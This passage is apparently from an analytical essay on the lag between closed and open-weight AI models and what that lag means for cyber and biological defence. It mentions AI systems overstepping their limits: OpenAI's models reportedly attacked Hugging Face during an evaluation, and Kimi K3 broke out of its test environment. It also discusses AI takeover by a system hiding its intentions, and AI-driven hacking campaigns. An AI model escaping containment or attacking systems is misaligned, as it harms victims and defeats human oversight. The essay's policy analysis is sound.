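If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, an open-weight model would have matched it between August and November. Kimi K3 had not matched it in July. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 jointly and found it "significantly below" the newest frontier models at hacking. But it beat GLM-5.2, and its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. Moonshot has since reduced the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro, which may give defenders a little longer.

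### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it thought no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a public release. It gave the model to about 50 partners that build or maintain widely used software, and in June it announced it would add about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Microsoft expected its monthly updates to keep growing. CrowdStrike counted 206 fixes in Microsoft's June update, 622 in July's and 415 in August's, but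 those counts don't show how many of the flaws were found by an AI model.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, improved much more slowly. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model estimated that it had found 6,202 serious flaws. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 62 per cent as serious. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

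Maintainers would have to fix about 560 flaws a month to finish 3,900 in seven months, or 975 a month to finish in four. The count of 75 understates their progress, because Anthropic had reported many of the flaws only recently and had probably missed some patches. But Anthropic says the hard part is now checking and fixing flaws rather than finding them. A patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and it protects only the people who install it.

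The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that so few of the flaws had been patched and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. He also denied that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, withholding the model kept less from attackers than Anthropic supposed, since they could already find many of the same flaws with commercially available models. However, AISI's results support Anthropic's view that Mythos Preview was unusually good at carrying out attacks, which is a different skill from finding flaws.

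Companies can fix their own code faster than volunteers can fix the open-source code that everyone uses. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7, a commercially available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. So a delay of some months may be long enough for a browser maker with a large security team but too short for a small open-source project that thousands of companies depend on.

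### Public models in attack and defence

Attackers are already using models that anyone can download. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that a China-linked spy group used a program called ARTEX "along with DeepSeek and another commercial LLM". ARTEX gives a language model hacking tools and divides the work of an intrusion among several agents.

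In the 11 days from 17 October, the group attacked more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and American defence companies, in at least 14 countries, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine of the organisations. It also told reporters that about 140 were compromised, but The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) explains that this figure includes cases in which the company had only moderate confidence.

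The agents mainly added speed. A person still gave them instructions at key points, and they used familiar techniques. A human hacker typically types up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. CrowdStrike expects such tools to allow "small teams to quickly scale intrusions across many targets simultaneously", as quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*.

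It was probably cheap, too. The planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in one intrusion. At the prices AISI estimated for its simulated attacks, that many tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro and $1,190 with Claude Opus.

A longer delay before DeepSeek's release might not have helped some of the victims, because defenders can fail to use the extra time, however long it is. The attackers got into a Greek government body using a 2022 file of authentication keys that had probably never been changed. The owner had years to change them and needed no AI or new invention to do it.

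Press accounts don't make clear whether the group ran DeepSeek's weights itself or paid for a hosted service. If the group used DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could have cut it off, and the case is evidence of lax monitoring rather than of the danger of open weights. Closed models can be misused too. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that one group used Claude Code inside a Taiwanese company's systems, and that a firm selling hacking software got help from ChatGPT.

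NDTV's main source, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5, says that Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine work. The groups liked DeepSeek because it had weak guardrails and was cheap to run. TeamT5 had recorded no attacks using the stronger Kimi K3, and thought the model was too expensive for hackers to run. So the buffer can last somewhat longer than the lag in publication, at least against attackers without much money.

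Better software can also make a public model more dangerous after the model is released. ARTEX, an AI hacking framework, reportedly works with American models as well as DeepSeek's. Its author withdrew the code in October because people were misusing it, but copies are still circulating, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

The best-documented case on the defenders' side is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 in July, after closed models' guardrails had blocked its requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the requests contained real attack commands and the guardrails couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. By running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, the team analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days, and kept the stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house.

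The team needed only a fairly good model that would do the work, and GLM-5.2 was good enough despite being months behind the frontier. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before an attack, but says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Providers could also solve much of the problem by approving defenders in advance, as Anthropic has begun to do for security professionals.

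### When months are not enough

A delay is unusually useful for software because one engineer's fix can reach millions of computers within days. Biological defences take longer. A vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it, and Amodei expects defences against AI-assisted biological attacks to take years. Even the eight- to ten-month lag on private benchmarks would cover only part of that time.

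Some biological defences can be put in place sooner than others. Toner's suggestions include stockpiling protective equipment, screening orders for synthetic DNA and developing a universal flu vaccine. A government could stockpile masks much sooner than it could get a new vaccine. Toner says she isn't an expert and offers the list only as a sketch.

Early warning matters most where defences take a long time to build. OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded in 2025 that the buffer for that ability had already begun. Governments had therefore had more than a year to prepare by December 2026, regardless of the lag between closed and open-weight models.

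The buffer may provide no protection against a system that is more capable than its makers and acts against them, because such a system would probably appear first inside a leading laboratory, before anyone could publish its weights. The July attack on Hugging Face was a mild example of this problem. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its own models, whose weights were private, had carried it out during an evaluation.

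Nobody knows which defence would work, either, so we can't compare the time needed to build one with the buffer. Toner says that her argument doesn't cover this danger, because people have long experience of criminals with new tools but none of machines smarter than themselves. She looks more favourably on policies aimed at the frontier because she finds them more practical. She argues that chip export controls can't stop someone from running eight GPUs in a basement, but could realistically reduce how many developers can build the largest computing clusters.

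Open-weight models could still add to the danger later. Ding and Anderson report that in a test by AISI, Kimi K3 broke out of its testing environment, though it didn't try to attack other companies' websites. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the lag would help if the leading closed models were aligned, meaning that they reliably did what their makers intended. Those models could then spend about six months preparing for a dangerous open-weight model. But he says nobody yet knows how to align AI.

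### Waiting for a first small disaster

Alexander thinks open-weight AI probably can't last, but he wouldn't try to ban it now. He thinks the public hates taking precautions against a disaster that hasn't happened and overreacts once one has, so people worried about AI should save their political influence for dangers where the first warning would come too late. He counts an AI takeover among these, because a clever adversary would hide its intentions until it was ready.

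He doesn't put hacking there. He expects that if criminals used open-weight models to do billions of dollars of damage, governments would act long before the internet collapsed. He accepts that people would be hurt in the meantime, but thinks a campaign for an early ban would fail anyway. Waiting also gives supporters of open models a chance to prove him wrong, which he thinks they deserve because open weights could keep ordinary people from depending on a few companies.

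Biology is a harder case for his argument. He points out that the median non-state bioterrorist incident on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He reasons that AI will make terrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an early attack might kill two people instead of one, and governments would then ban everything.

His own strongest objection is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack in the interval. If attempts occur at random and at a steady rate,

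chance of no warning = e^(−attempts per year × length of the interval in years)

Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If each doubling takes two months, the interval lasts 18 months. With one attempt every two years, the chance of no warning in that time is 47 per cent. Alexander replies that AI will make attempts more common as well as more deadly. With two attempts a year, the chance would fall to 5 per cent. His plan depends heavily on this rate, which nobody knows. An attempt also counts as a warning only if investigators notice that AI helped.

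The assumption that small harms come first is also weaker for diseases that spread from person to person. Anthrax and ricin, two of his examples, don't, so the harm depends largely on how much of the stuff the attacker can make and deliver. For a contagious disease, let *R* be the average number of people each patient infects. As long as *R* is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one patient has on average

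total cases = 1 ÷ (1 − *R*)

One initial infection leads to an average of 2 cases in total when *R*, the average number of people each case infects, is 0.5, and 10 when *R* is 0.9. Above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until immunity or public health measures stop it. A modest gain in an attacker's skill could therefore change the outcome from a handful of cases to a pandemic, with no medium-sized disaster in between.

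Hacking fits Alexander's assumption much better, since small attacks happen every day. It is less certain that governments will respond as he predicts. By early December 2026, neither the July intrusion nor the October campaign had led the United States to restrict the publication of weights. Perhaps neither did enough damage to count as the warning he has in mind.

Even after a swift ban, the model used in the first disaster would still be in circulation, and someone could later write a better version of ARTEX for it. Waiting is therefore reasonable only if the models already public when the disaster happens can't do something far worse. It also works better if governments can act within days to stop a developer from publishing a stronger model. China's proposed licences would give its officials a way to do that, but the United States has no general procedure for it.
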